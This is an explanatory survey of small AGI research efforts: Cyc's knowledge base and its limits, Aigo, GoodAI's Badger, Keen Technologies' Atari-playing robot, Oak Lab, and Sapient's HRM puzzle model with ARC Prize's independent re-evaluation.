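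Lenat and Marcus point out that this is an argument rather than a proof, because most of the rules are only usually true. The parent might be in tears, for example, or concentrating on filming. If each of the six steps held 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole argument would hold about 74 percent of the time (0.95⁶). Cyc often produces arguments with a hundred steps, and even if each step held 99 percent of the time, the conclusion would follow only about 37 percent of the time. Real arguments are safer than this because some steps, like the one from daughters to children, never fail, but the risk of error still grows with length.

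OpenCog deals with this problem by calculating probabilities. Cyc's early versions also attached a number to each assertion, but the staff made the numbers up, sometimes to the fourth or fifth decimal place, so that one rule would narrowly outrank another. Lenat dropped most of the numbers. Cyc now treats a rule as true by default and compares the arguments for and against a conclusion. That seems reasonable when nobody knows the real probabilities, though it catches a mistake only if someone has entered the facts that support the other side.

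### 1,100 specialists

Lenat wanted Cyc to be able to represent anything that people say, including statements about what one country hopes another country believes. This requires a very expressive logic, in which reasoning is extremely slow. Most builders of similar systems chose a simpler logic, but Cycorp kept the expressive one and added faster methods for particular kinds of problems.

One of these methods handles chains of location. To work out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general reasoner might have to go from city to state to country to planet and so on. Cyc works out these chains in advance, so it can look up the answer. Another method solves quadratic equations, and another balances chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these specialised reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. On each problem, the most efficient reasoner that can make progress does so, and then all of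 them are considered for what is left.

Cyc's general reasoner was supposed to be the last resort, but Lenat admits that it timed out on more than a million queries in a row. The team quietly switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

This is clever engineering, but it is awkward for a project that aimed at general intelligence. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the staff would ask human experts how they did it so quickly, and often wrote a new reasoner based on the answer. Companies build narrow AI in much the same way. Lenat could reply that intelligence is a large collection of special tricks, and that 1,100 of them with a shared store of knowledge are far more useful than 1,100 separate programs. But for that to lead to general AI, Cyc would eventually have to start finding the tricks itself.

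### The pump

Lenat expected people to enter knowledge until Cyc knew enough to read, a stage he called priming the pump. Cyc would then learn most things from text, and once it had caught up with human knowledge, it would run its own experiments.

In 1990 Lenat thought that by 1995 Cyc would have enough hand-entered knowledge to start learning by itself. In 1995 he had "very high" hopes for language understanding and machine learning over the next ten years. In 2001 he predicted that Cyc would have 100 million assertions by 2007, roughly what a person knows, and would have learned everything humanity knows by about 2011. In 2016 he spoke of the project's "doneness". Yet Lenat and Marcus say that in 2023 people were still checking each assertion by hand before it was added to Cyc.

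The best estimate of Cyc's total size and cost comes from a critical essay by Yuxi Liu, which Tsai (2025) quotes in *Obituary for Cyc*. Liu estimates that Cyc's roughly 30 million assertions took 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or about $7 per assertion and $100,000 per person-year. Lenat and Marcus give the same figure for labour but say only that there are "tens of millions" of assertions. By Liu's figures, Cyc cost less over four decades than Vicarious did over one, but it had less than a third of the assertions that Lenat had expected by 2007.

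The difficulty was translating English into logic. Cyc could turn its own assertions into stiff but readable English fairly early on, but the reverse is much harder because English is full of ambiguities that a reader needs common sense to resolve. Lenat knew this in 1995, and it was his reason for entering the first million assertions by hand. But either Cyc needed much more knowledge than he thought, or it needed something else as well. In a 2006 test, a system that combined Cyc with statistical methods turned sentences into correct assertions only about half the time.

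Cycorp also tried to build tools that would let outside experts enter what they knew without learning logic. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had a programme with this aim, and Stephen Reed managed Cycorp's part in it. He recalls that DARPA was satisfied with the work, but that the tools never met Cycorp's own expectations because its specialists still had to step in.

### What customers bought

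Cycorp won its first large government contract in 1996, and by 2005 about half its revenue came from US government agencies. One contract, worth $9.8 million, was for a controversial surveillance programme called Total Information Awareness. Another paid for a database of more than 2,000 terrorists and 6,500 attacks, which intelligence analysts could query in nearly ordinary English. According to Lenat, the company made a profit, had no debt and belonged almost entirely to its employees. He estimated in 2005 that perhaps half the funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

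Companies supplied the other half of the revenue. IBM and the drug maker Glaxo Wellcome were customers by 1997. From 2007 the Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to find heart patients for research, such as everyone who had received a certain type of replacement valve. A researcher typed a request, chose from the interpretations Cyc offered, and got back a list. Lenat said that the project had needed about 120,000 new assertions, but that 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used in its answers had been in the system before the project. This is probably the best evidence that Cyc's general knowledge was useful, though it would be stronger if someone had compared Cyc with an ordinary medical database on the same requests.

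MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a possible case of insider dealing that Cyc detected. An old organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. The example shows common sense at work, though a programmer who knew what to look for could have written that rule in an afternoon. A few former employees have made a similar point in anonymous online posts, claiming, without confirmation from anyone else, that much of what looked like common sense in Cycorp's projects was code written for the customer.

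The question is hard to settle because outsiders have seen so little of Cyc. Marcus and his colleague Ernest Davis complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it. Cycorp released a free subset, OpenCyc, but withdrew it in 2017. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023), who builds mathematical software, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but says he never managed to use it himself. Even Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, calls it "unwieldy in its implementation" and says the biggest problem for academics was that it was proprietary.

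### Hanson and Yudkowsky on Cyc

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the dangers of AI, disagreed about Cyc during a longer debate over whether a single small project could suddenly leap ahead of everyone. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky admired EURISKO and thought Lenat had been wasting his time ever since. Hanson replied that anyone who admired EURISKO that much should take seriously the lesson its inventor drew from it, that an AI's design matters less than how much it knows. He thought Cyc's knowledge was spectacular in size and scope, and he expected serious AI projects to import it if knowledge was as important as Lenat believed.

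Yudkowsky's main objection was that Cyc did not contain knowledge at all. As a test, he proposed replacing every English name in the system with a meaningless label and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess just as well if its programmers had called the bishop G41. But if Cyc's entry for dogs became "every G17 is a G18", it would be hard to see what made it about dogs. Yudkowsky thought Cyc might pass the test for a few simple mathematical ideas, such as the number four, but for nothing in the real world. In his view, the English names had made it look much more knowledgeable than it was.

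One reader answered with an idea from cryptography. A very short coded message could mean almost anything, but a long one usually has only one sensible reading. Similarly, "every G17 is a G18" could be about anything, but given thousands of statements about G17s, including their legs, their barking and their dislike of G52s, perhaps only dogs fit. If so, a large enough Cyc would be about the real world. This is a good reply to the claim that the symbols are meaningless, but Cyc still could not recognise a dog, or notice that something its staff had entered about dogs was false.

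Hanson also argued that machines should be able to use Cyc before they could read ordinary human writing, since Cyc is much tidier. A commenter on his post questioned this, and the doubt was justified, because large language models learned from enormous amounts of untidy text without needing Cyc. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores the debate's predictions against later events, says Hanson had partly conceded by 2011, when he allowed that Cyc might have the wrong content or format. It awards this point to Yudkowsky but gives Hanson the better record on the importance of computing power, which Yudkowsky had played down.

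Lenat seems to have been right that an AI needs a vast amount of everyday knowledge, but wrong about where it would come from. He dismissed learning from text as a "free lunch". In 1995 he wrote that statistics could not determine who "they" refers to in the sentence about the police and the demonstrators. Language models, which learn from statistical patterns in text, now handle such sentences easily.

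Lenat and Marcus nevertheless defended Cyc in July 2023. They argued that a trustworthy AI must be able to show its reasoning, correct itself when it learns something new, and say where its facts came from, and that Cyc could do these things while language models could not. Some of their examples are now dated, such as ChatGPT telling them that there was no way to know whether Romeo dies during *Romeo and Juliet*. But the argument about explanations still has some force, since a language model's account of its reasoning may not match what produced the answer, whereas Cyc's explanation is the reasoning it used. Lenat and Marcus proposed combining the two systems, treating a language model's claim as suspect if Cyc can find no argument for it, and Cyc's deduction as suspect if it hardly ever appears in human writing. This would make Cyc a useful checker, a much smaller role than Lenat had planned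 for it.

Lenat died the following month. Cycorp went on advertising its services. In 2025 Liu wrote to ask who was running the company, how big Cyc had become and whether anyone had tried it on standard AI tests, but received no reply.

### Aigo

Peter Voss, who has run AI companies since 2001, now runs Aigo. He also co-wrote *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, the 2023 paper that describes the low funding for cognitive architectures as regrettable. He shares Lenat's view that large neural networks are a dead end, but unlike Lenat, he wants his system to learn nearly everything for itself.

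In *The Secret is Out*, Voss describes the design as an "integrated neuro-symbolic architecture". Many neuro-symbolic systems connect a neural network to a separate reasoning program, but Aigo's is supposed to keep everything it knows, including its skills, in a single form that perception, language and reasoning share. When it learns something, it checks the new idea against what it already knows and fits it in immediately. A process Voss calls metacognition monitors and directs the learning. The system learns by matching, completing, associating and generalising patterns, and by imitation. It is meant to run on one ordinary computer. Like Hawkins, Voss rejects the usual way of training neural networks.

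The staff teach it roughly as one would teach a child, with simple examples and exercises first, then harder ones. About half of the 12 employees are "AI psychologists", who write the lessons and design tests of what the system has understood. Voss says the system has reached the language and reasoning of a three- or four-year-old, after less than ten person-years of work and with no spending on cloud computing. He says the team is now working on age five. The final goal is a system that can learn any mental task a clever, educated remote worker could, with no more help or time.

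Voss offers human children as evidence that this is possible. They learn to talk without trillions of words or a power station's worth of electricity, so he argues there must be a more efficient way to learn than the one language models use. This is a fair point, and the Thousand Brains Project makes a similar one. But children's brains evolved over a very long time, and it is not clear that Voss's fairly short list of mechanisms includes what evolution built into them.

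The most striking claim is that only engineering remains. Voss acknowledges many specific problems but sees no fundamental ones, and says the biggest obstacle is the size of the team. He thinks Aigo could finish in 18 to 24 months with about 50 more people. If each of the 62 people cost as much as Cycorp's staff did, the work would cost between $9 million and $12 million. Even three times that would be very little to spend on human-level AI, and less than SingularityNET, the Hyperon developers' sponsor, has planned to spend on computing centres.

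Voss says little about how good the present system is. He mentions the company's own tests and standard psychological ones, but gives no scores. "Four-year-old level" is also vague. A program might do well on a list of questions written for four-year-olds while being unable to do most of what they can do, such as follow a story, tell a lie or find their way round a kitchen. We also can't infer much about the later years from progress between three and four. Aigo's people prepare the early lessons by hand, and the plan depends on the system needing less and less of this help until it can "hit the books" largely by itself. Lenat had the same hope for Cyc, which stalled at that step.

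Voss has also changed course before. In about 2019 he had a prototype that did impressively in demonstrations. The company then moved into call centres, where customers needed something reliable quickly, so his staff added many hand-written rules for language and business. He calls this stepping into the "Narrow AI Trap" and says he did it knowingly. The commercial product has brought in more than $100 million in revenue. In late 2024 he returned to AGI, and his team removed the hand-written rules and put back vision and other senses.

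This is unusually successful for a small AGI company, and most of the companies on the 2020 list would have welcomed it. But the product's revenue evidently did not leave enough profit to hire 50 people. Around the start of 2026, Voss was still looking for a "strategic partner" who shared his vision. If he finds one, his schedule would put adult-level AGI roughly two years later.

### GoodAI

Unlike Voss, Marek Rosa could pay for research himself when he set up GoodAI in 2014, so he needed neither a product nor a partner to begin. The company also looked for outside ideas through a public competition, the General AI Challenge.

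*BADGER* (2019) sets out GoodAI's most distinctive proposal, an architecture called Badger. A Badger agent consists of many small units, called experts, that send each other messages. All the experts follow the same policy, a learned set of rules for how to process a message and what to send next. They differ only in what their memories contain.

Learning happens in two loops. In the outer loop, training adjusts the shared policy over many different tasks, rewarding policies that make the whole group good at learning. In the inner loop, the policy stays fixed, and the experts have to learn a new task by exchanging messages and updating their memories. To learn an unfamiliar alphabet, for example, the experts in a Badger agent would update their memories, whereas an ordinary neural network would change the strengths of its connections.

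The programmers therefore don't have to write the agent's inner-loop learning method. The outer loop is supposed to discover it, and might find methods that nobody has thought of. Since every expert follows the same policy, one could in principle enlarge an agent by adding more experts without training each one separately. Goertzel's psynet also treated a mind as a population of small communicating agents, but Goertzel designed several kinds of agent, while GoodAI wanted one kind that could become whatever the task required.

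The proposal relies heavily on the outer loop, which has to find a policy that works for an expert in any position, on unseen tasks. That search may well get harder as the tasks become more varied. An agent could also appear to work for the wrong reason, because a single expert might be able to solve the task alone, without needing the messages.

The researchers knew this, and *BADGER* ends with a list of what they had still to show. They wanted evidence that the experts solve tasks together, that an agent can learn new skills without forgetting old ones, and that the design can handle harder problems. They had yet to try it on standard tests such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits often used by beginners in machine learning. They also wanted evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which the agent improves its own ability to improve. The last item was evidence that Badger's principles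 could lead to human-level AGI.

Voss regards the equivalent question about his own system as settled. GoodAI's researchers treated theirs as open, which makes their work easier to judge, but in 2019 Badger was a research programme and far from a working general AI. The company later turned to games, AI agents and drones. Rosa already knew the games business, and a simulated world is a cheap place to test an agent, so the move into games and agents was less abrupt than Aigo's move into call centres. Drones are further from the original aim, because they can be useful and earn money with much less than general intelligence.

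## Keen Technologies and Oak Lab

Like Rosa, John Carmack came to AGI from video games with enough money to pay for the research himself. He was lead programmer on Doom and Quake, ran Armadillo Aerospace, a small rocket company, and became chief technology officer of Oculus, a virtual-reality company that Facebook bought for $2 billion. According to Dallas Innovates' *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup* (2022), his interest in AGI came partly from Sam Altman's attempt to recruit him to OpenAI. In late 2019, Carmack cut back to a consulting role at Oculus and planned to study AI as a "Victorian gentleman scientist", at his own pace and expense.

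Carmack found that he was "still not committing". In August 2022 his new company, Keen Technologies, raised $20 million from investors including Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, and the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Carmack said he could have funded it himself but would be more disciplined with other people's money at stake. He had run his rocket company, Armadillo Aerospace, alongside his software work, and he concluded from watching Elon Musk that he had not been "all-in" enough. That December he left Meta, Facebook's parent company, to work on Keen full-time.

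Carmack worked from an upstairs office in his Dallas house. Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack's New Holy Grail* names his first two hires as Gloria Kennickell, a local engineer, and his brother Peter, who handled the finances from Kansas City. By 2025 Keen had six researchers, including Carmack.

### The case for a very small team

Carmack thought AGI was only about half a dozen insights away and would probably take fewer lines of code than people had assumed. If he was right, a large staff would help little, because the hard part would be having the ideas. He also thought universities and big technology companies suffered from "groupthink", and that someone from a different branch of engineering might see what they had missed. He gave the effort a 60 percent chance of initial success by 2030.

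A 60 percent chance of AGI by 2030 is a confident forecast. If AGI needs six independent and equally likely insights, each must have about a 92 percent chance of arriving by 2030 for the chance of getting all six to be 60 percent (0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61). This calculation makes the forecast look less plausible than it is, because one discovery may well lead to the next and people outside Keen could supply some of them. But nobody can know how many discoveries are missing until they have been made.

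The claim about short code is easier to believe, but short code helps a small team less than it seems to. The program that defines a large language model is also fairly short, but by Javaheri's estimate, training Gemini Ultra cost more than nine times what Keen had raised. Six people might write the right program and still be unable to afford to run it. Carmack's bet makes the most sense if one of the missing insights is a way to learn from far less experience.

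Carmack's investors could back Keen even if they thought success unlikely, because the potential return was so large. Bryan Chambers of Capital Factory, a Texas firm that took part in the round, told Dallas Innovates that backing someone like Carmack was a "total moonshot", and that success would make Keen one of the most valuable companies in history. Vicarious's backers had reasoned in much the same way.

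### Sutton arrives, with a date

In September 2023 Richard Sutton joined Carmack at Keen Technologies. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program, or agent, tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. He co-wrote the field's standard textbook and later shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He kept his posts at the University of Alberta and at Amii, the province's AI institute.

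Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023) announced that the two men were working towards a "genuine AI prototype by 2030", including "AGI signs of life", but defined neither phrase. In The Logic's *AI pioneer Sutton partners with ex Meta executives startup to combat industry*, Sutton described a more modest goal of fundamental algorithms that could feed into an intelligent program by 2030. A year earlier, Carmack had talked about AGI as a "universal remote worker" able to do the jobs that people do through a computer, which is close to Voss's final goal for Aigo. Keen could produce useful algorithms by 2030 and still be far from building such a worker.

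### Why a robot plays Atari

Carmack presented Keen's work in 2025 at Upper Bound, Amii's annual conference in Edmonton. His slides, Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, include several missteps. He had programmed at too low a level, put off larger experiments for too long, and spent time on an old Sega console. He had also planned for agents to learn by watching video, but had decided this could wait.

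Carmack had settled on games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s, although DeepMind and others had already trained programs to play most of them well. He argued that the high scores exist, "given enough time", but that many critical questions are still open. Atari games are also varied, and nobody designed them to suit a particular AI method. He worried that with Minecraft or Pokémon, researchers would be tempted to read the positions of objects from the game's memory. Vicarious's Schema Network had relied on similar help.

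Carmack thought the main problem with earlier Atari research was that the game usually stopped after each frame until the program chose a move, however long that took. One of his slides read, "Reality is not a turn based game." Many programs also play dozens of copies of a game at once, which he called a crutch. Keen therefore built a robot that had to keep up with a game running in real time.

The robot has a camera pointed at a small screen and three motors that push a real Atari joystick and its fire button. The published version plays on a cheap miniature computer that imitates an Atari console, although Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) describes it as playing a real one. Carmack was surprised that the trickiest part was getting the robot to read the score. Keen instead displayed square barcodes next to the game to signal when the robot gains or loses points. The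 barcodes can show only +1, 0 or −1, not the number of points.

Carmack also meant the robot as a challenge to other people. The Notes by Lex blog post *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots* quotes his notes for the talk, in which he suggests that anyone who thinks AGI in a robot body is close should give a dancing humanoid a joystick and ask it to learn an obscure video game. The blogger replies that a language model might manage this if someone trained it on enough recordings of robots playing games. It might, but it would depend on those recordings, and Carmack wants a machine that can learn a new game by itself.

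### The trouble with delay

In *Physical Atari* (2026), Keen researchers Javed, Modayil and colleagues measured how long their robot takes to respond to something on the screen. It took about 165 milliseconds, similar to a person's reaction time, not counting the time the neural network needs to choose a move. The game advances about ten frames in that time. The robot picks a new action 15 times a second, so it makes roughly two more decisions before the joystick responds to what the camera saw.

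The delay between an action and its visible effect makes it harder to learn which action caused which result. Some of the best programs for simulated Atari learn partly by predicting the next image from the action they have just taken. With a delay, the next image shows the effect of an earlier action, and Carmack reported that these programs performed poorly. Pairing each image with the action from a fixed number of frames earlier would help only if the delay never varied, and he wanted a more robust solution. Keen's network receives a running summary of the robot's recent actions along with the picture, so it has some information about actions that have not yet reached the joystick.

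A physical joystick causes a further problem because it may have to pass through other positions to reach the one the program selected. In the game Atlantis, this seems to have triggered unintended shots to the side.

To learn, the program estimates how much reward will follow each action, and then corrects the estimate using what happened next. The corrected value is:

```
target = r1 + 0.99 r2 + 0.99² r3 + ... + 0.99¹¹ r12 + 0.99¹² V
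```

Here r1 to r12 are the rewards in the next 12 camera frames, and V is the network's estimate of all later rewards. Twelve frames last 0.4 seconds, so the delay uses up about 40 percent of the window in which the program receives real rewards. Because of the factor of 0.99, a point one second away counts for 74 percent of its value, and a point ten seconds away for 5 percent. This is fine for Pong, but a remote worker has to do things whose benefits come weeks later.

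V is also an estimate, so its errors can compound. Carmack warned that a program that learns only from stored experience can develop "a coherent fantasy untested by reality". A robot that keeps playing gets new results that reveal its errors.

### One game after another

Forgetting is a deeper problem than delay, which is partly a matter of engineering. Most neural networks train on shuffled data, which Carmack calls a "blender". Each batch contains a bit of everything, so the network regularly practises everything it knows. An agent that learns from its own experience can't shuffle it. If it plays Pong for a week and then Seaquest for a week, each adjustment that improves its play at Seaquest also alters connections it relied on for Pong. Monty avoids this by keeping its model of each object separate, but Keen wanted one network to learn everything.

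Carmack ruled out the easy solutions, which were to tell the program which game it is playing, switch to a different set of weights for each game, or restart its learning settings whenever the game changes. A partial remedy is a replay buffer, a store of past experience that the program mixes with new experience as it learns. Carmack thought terabytes of storage would be reasonable for this, but left open whether even a giant buffer would be enough.

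He treats transfer as a separate problem, since an agent could remember every old game perfectly and still play a new one badly. He says an agent with the equivalent of years of play shouldn't "play like an idiot at the start" of a new game. He cites Gato, a DeepMind model trained on hundreds of tasks, as evidence that experience can even do harm. Learning a new Atari game from scratch was more effective than starting from the trained model.

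Carmack proposed measuring progress with a benchmark in which an agent cycles through eight games three times, playing each game for 400,000 frames per cycle, or just under two hours at normal speed. The total of 9.6 million frames is about what researchers already use for a standard test on 26 separate games. Only the scores from the last cycle would count, so an agent that forgot each game as it moved on would do badly. But an agent could do well by remembering each game separately, without applying what it learned in one game to the others, so the benchmark would test forgetting better than transfer. Carmack's slides have question marks after most of these numbers, and Keen does not seem to have published any results on the benchmark since.

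### What the robot learned

Much of the robot paper is about things breaking. Screws came loose, plastic gears wore out, and the robot jerked the joystick so roughly that it wore out too, although people use the same model for years. The researchers made the movements smoother, but then a stuck motor would draw too much current and need restarting by hand. They added a "reflex" that briefly switches the motor off when the current gets too high. After that, the robot ran for weeks without a mechanical failure. Javed and colleagues say that anyone can build the system for less than $1,000, presumably not counting the desktop computer that does the learning. Keen has released the code and the building instructions.

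In the main experiment, the robot spent five and a half hours learning each of six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers did four or five runs per game, around 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene. The robot improved at every game, with similar results across runs. The paper reports average reward per step and gives no human scores for comparison, so it doesn't show how good the robot became. In 2025 Carmack had said only that human-level performance "looks feasible".

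The second experiment is more relevant to AGI. The researchers let the robot learn for six hours and then moved the trained program to another robot of the same design, where it did worse on all six games. In Pong it still moved the paddle towards the ball but kept narrowly missing. In the two games where the researchers let the program keep learning on the new robot, it improved.

Javed and colleagues take this as evidence that robots should keep learning after they leave the laboratory. It is some evidence, but the program had used only one robot, so nothing in its training prepared it for small differences between robots. Roboticists often train a program on many slightly different simulated bodies so that it can handle such differences. The researchers did not try that, though they suggest comparing their approach with training in simulation as future work.

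Keen has shown that a fairly standard learning method works in real time on cheap hardware. This is useful to other researchers, who previously had no affordable robot that could withstand weeks of trial and error. But the robot learned each game separately, and the paper has no results on forgetting or on transfer between games, the problems that made Atari worth returning to.

### Oak Lab

On July 13, 2026, Sutton announced that he and Khurram Javed were leaving Keen to start a company called Oak Lab. They had been two of Keen's six researchers, and Javed was the first author of the robot paper, published the month before. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton praised Carmack and described the new company as following "a slightly different path". Sutton also called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said that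 they needed "fundamentally new ideas" instead of more tweaks.

Carmack had his own doubts about deep learning, asking in his slides whether neural networks, and the usual way of training them, are "even the right thing". But Keen's robot uses an ordinary neural network, and three-quarters of each batch it learns from comes from its replay buffer. Oak Lab wants to do without such a buffer. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, its algorithms learn from experience as it arrives, without storing or replaying it.

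The reasoning behind this is what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents. An agent can therefore only approximate the world roughly. An approximation that suits one part of the world will be wrong in another, so the agent has to keep adjusting as it moves around. A language model's weights do not change while people use it. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview by one of Oak Lab's investors, Sutton says it is odd to expect expert ability from something that has stopped learning.

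Their interviewer, Sonya Huang, raised two good objections. The first was that language models can already store memories about a user and learn within a conversation. Sutton answered that the models' weights stay the same. That matters only if changing the weights can achieve something that notes and a long conversation cannot. Huang's second objection was that the newest self-driving car companies have trained their systems largely in simulators. Javed replied that engineers had to build those simulators and correct them whenever they failed to match the road. He wants agents to learn their own models of the world and correct those models themselves. That would clearly be better, but his reply implies that the existing method works wherever a problem is valuable enough to justify hiring the engineers.

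Sutton also says in the interview that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable", using the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he helped to develop. It regularly resets a few of a network's least useful units so that the network can keep learning new things. Catastrophic forgetting is a different problem, the loss of what a network has already learned, and the algorithm's success in keeping networks able to learn does not show that it will prevent forgetting.

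The design seems to build on an earlier proposal by Sutton. 钟 (2026), in *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战*, says the company will develop his OaK architecture, short for Options and Knowledge. An option is a course of action that lasts for some time, such as walking to the door. The agent learns to predict where each option leads and plans with options instead of individual movements. This might help with the short horizon of Keen's robot, since a plan with a few long steps can reach much further ahead than one with steps that each last a fifteenth of a second.

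Oak Lab's long-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters, or adjustable numbers, that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. That allows an average of 20 trillionths of a watt per parameter, or about 1.3 trillionths of a joule per decision if the agent made 15 decisions a second, as Keen's robot does. Fetching a number from a computer's main memory takes much more energy than that. The agent would therefore have to leave nearly all its parameters idle at any given moment, as Numenta's sparse networks do, or run on a new kind of chip. BetaKit calls the target a "holy grail", and Oak Lab does not appear to have set a date for it.

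In November 2026 Javed announced that Oak Lab had raised money. *Richard Sutton's Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital* (Cole, 2026) reports that Radical and Sequoia led the round with Amplify Partners, and that the amount is undisclosed. Sequoia has now backed both Keen and the company that broke away from it.

### Keen and the 2030 deadline

As of early December 2026, Keen does not seem to have announced a product, a second round of funding or replacements for Sutton and Javed. The lack of a product is unsurprising, since Carmack described the company's work as "research, not product". Keen probably does not need money urgently. If each of six researchers cost $500,000 a year, including computers, the original $20 million would last more than six years, and Carmack has said that he could fund his own work on AGI for the rest of his life. Losing Sutton and Javed,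 a third of the research team, is a bigger setback, especially as Sutton helped to invent the field that Keen works in.

Keen's 2030 date has not yet passed. So far it has a reliable robot, a clear list of unsolved problems and no published solution to the hardest of them. It has not said that it has found any of the half-dozen insights. A reasonable sign of life would be an agent that learned its eighth game faster because it had played the other seven, and could still play the first. Such an agent would be far from a universal remote worker, but it would be a real advance on what Keen has published, and the equipment to test for it already exists.

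## Sapient Intelligence and Integral AI

Keen has not announced a breakthrough, but two other small companies did in 2025, both with neural networks they described as brain-like. Sapient Intelligence, based in Singapore, released its code, and outsiders analyzed the design in detail within weeks. Integral AI, which works from Tokyo and Silicon Valley, announced the "world's first AGI-capable model" and has given outsiders very little to examine.

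### How HRM solves a puzzle

Sapient Intelligence (2025) called itself an "AGI research company" in the press release that accompanied the code for HRM, a puzzle-solving network. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had described the network in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. HRM has about 27 million parameters, while DeepSeek R1, a well-known language model of the time, has 671 billion, about 25,000 times as many.

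Language models usually work through a hard problem by writing out their reasoning. Wang and colleagues call this a crutch, because one wrong step can derail everything after it. HRM does its reasoning in lists of numbers that nobody reads. It consists of two small transformers, a fast one for details and a slow one that is meant to plan, and each has its own list, or state, as a working memory. One pass through the network goes like this:

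```
repeat 2 times:
    repeat 2 times:
        fast state = F(fast state, slow state, puzzle)
    slow state = S(slow state, fast state)
answer = decode(slow state)
```

F and S are the two transformers. The slow state stays fixed while the fast one changes twice. Then the slow state changes, which gives the fast transformer a new starting point. Wang and colleagues argue that this prevents a common problem in which networks that run repeatedly settle too early and further steps achieve nothing.

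HRM then repeats the whole pass up to 16 times, each time starting from the states the previous pass reached. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after every pass and adjusts the network, so HRM learns to improve half-finished answers. It also learns to estimate when to stop. Each transformer has four layers, so a full run is equivalent to a network with 4 × 6 × 16 = 384 layers, although HRM stores only eight. On Sudoku, HRM's intermediate answers look like those of someone who tries a number, hits a dead end and backtracks.

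### The scores Sapient claimed

Wang and colleagues tested HRM on three kinds of puzzle. ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks that François Chollet began in 2019. Each puzzle has two or three examples of a coloured grid before and after a change, and the solver gets two attempts to apply the same change to a new grid. Sudoku-Extreme is a collection of very hard Sudokus, and in Maze-Hard the solver must find the shortest route through a large maze. The table compares HRM with an ordinary transformer of the same size and with o3-mini-high, an OpenAI language model.

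| Test | HRM | Ordinary transformer | o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3% | 21.0% | 34.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder) | 5.0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Sudoku-Extreme | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Maze-Hard | 74.5% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for o3-mini-high are less damning than they look. HRM was trained on exactly these kinds of puzzle and can do nothing else. Conventional software also solves Sudoku easily, and Wang and colleagues used a conventional solver to grade the difficulty of their puzzles. The ordinary transformer is a better comparison because it had the same training data as HRM.

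Sapient also oversold the results. It claimed in its summary that HRM achieved "nearly perfect performance" on Sudoku and mazes with only 1,000 training samples, but with that many samples HRM scored 55 percent on Sudoku and 74.5 percent on mazes. The nearly perfect Sudoku results came from experiments with 3.8 million training puzzles. The figure of 1,000 also excludes the altered copies that the programmers made of each Sudoku and ARC-AGI puzzle, up to 1,000 per puzzle, for example by swapping digits or colours. This is a legitimate technique, but someone has to know which alterations leave the rules of the puzzle intact.

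### What ARC Prize found

HRM attracted millions of views online, and ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, investigated it. Sapient's scores came from public puzzles, which a developer can tune a system to fit, even unintentionally. ARC Prize keeps a separate, hidden set offline. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that HRM solved 32 percent of 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, in a run that took about nine hours and cost $148.50.

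ARC Prize considered HRM's score of 32 percent impressive for such a small model. The drop of about nine points from the public score was at the high end of what ARC Prize expected, but it thought a badly overfitted system might have scored 10 percent or less. With only 100 puzzles, luck could easily move the score by five points (√(0.32 × 0.68 / 100) ≈ 0.047), so we can't tell whether HRM is better or worse than o3-mini-high. On ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2 percent, or two or three puzzles out of 120, which ARC Prize did not regard as meaningful progress.

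ARC Prize then ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. Sapient's own comparison could not show how much the hierarchy contributed, because HRM had both the two-speed design and a learned procedure for repeating its passes, while the ordinary transformer had neither. When ARC Prize put an ordinary transformer of the same size inside HRM's refinement loop, the transformer scored within about five points of HRM. HRM also used more computing power, which may explain part of the gap.

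The loop mattered much more. Allowing a second pass raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. On these puzzles, the loop seems to help mainly by improving what HRM learns during training, and less by adding computation during the test. A network trained with 16 passes but limited to one in the test still beat a network trained with one by more than 15 points. Sudoku may be different, since Wang and colleagues found that extra passes during the test helped there.

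The altered copies of the puzzles were also essential, although 300 per puzzle worked nearly as well as 1,000.

ARC Prize also tested how much training on some puzzles helps HRM solve others. Sapient had trained it on 960 puzzles, including the 400 in the test, for which it used the worked examples but not the answers. When ARC Prize removed the other 560, the score fell only from 41 to 31 percent, so most of HRM's score came from training on the worked examples of the test puzzles.

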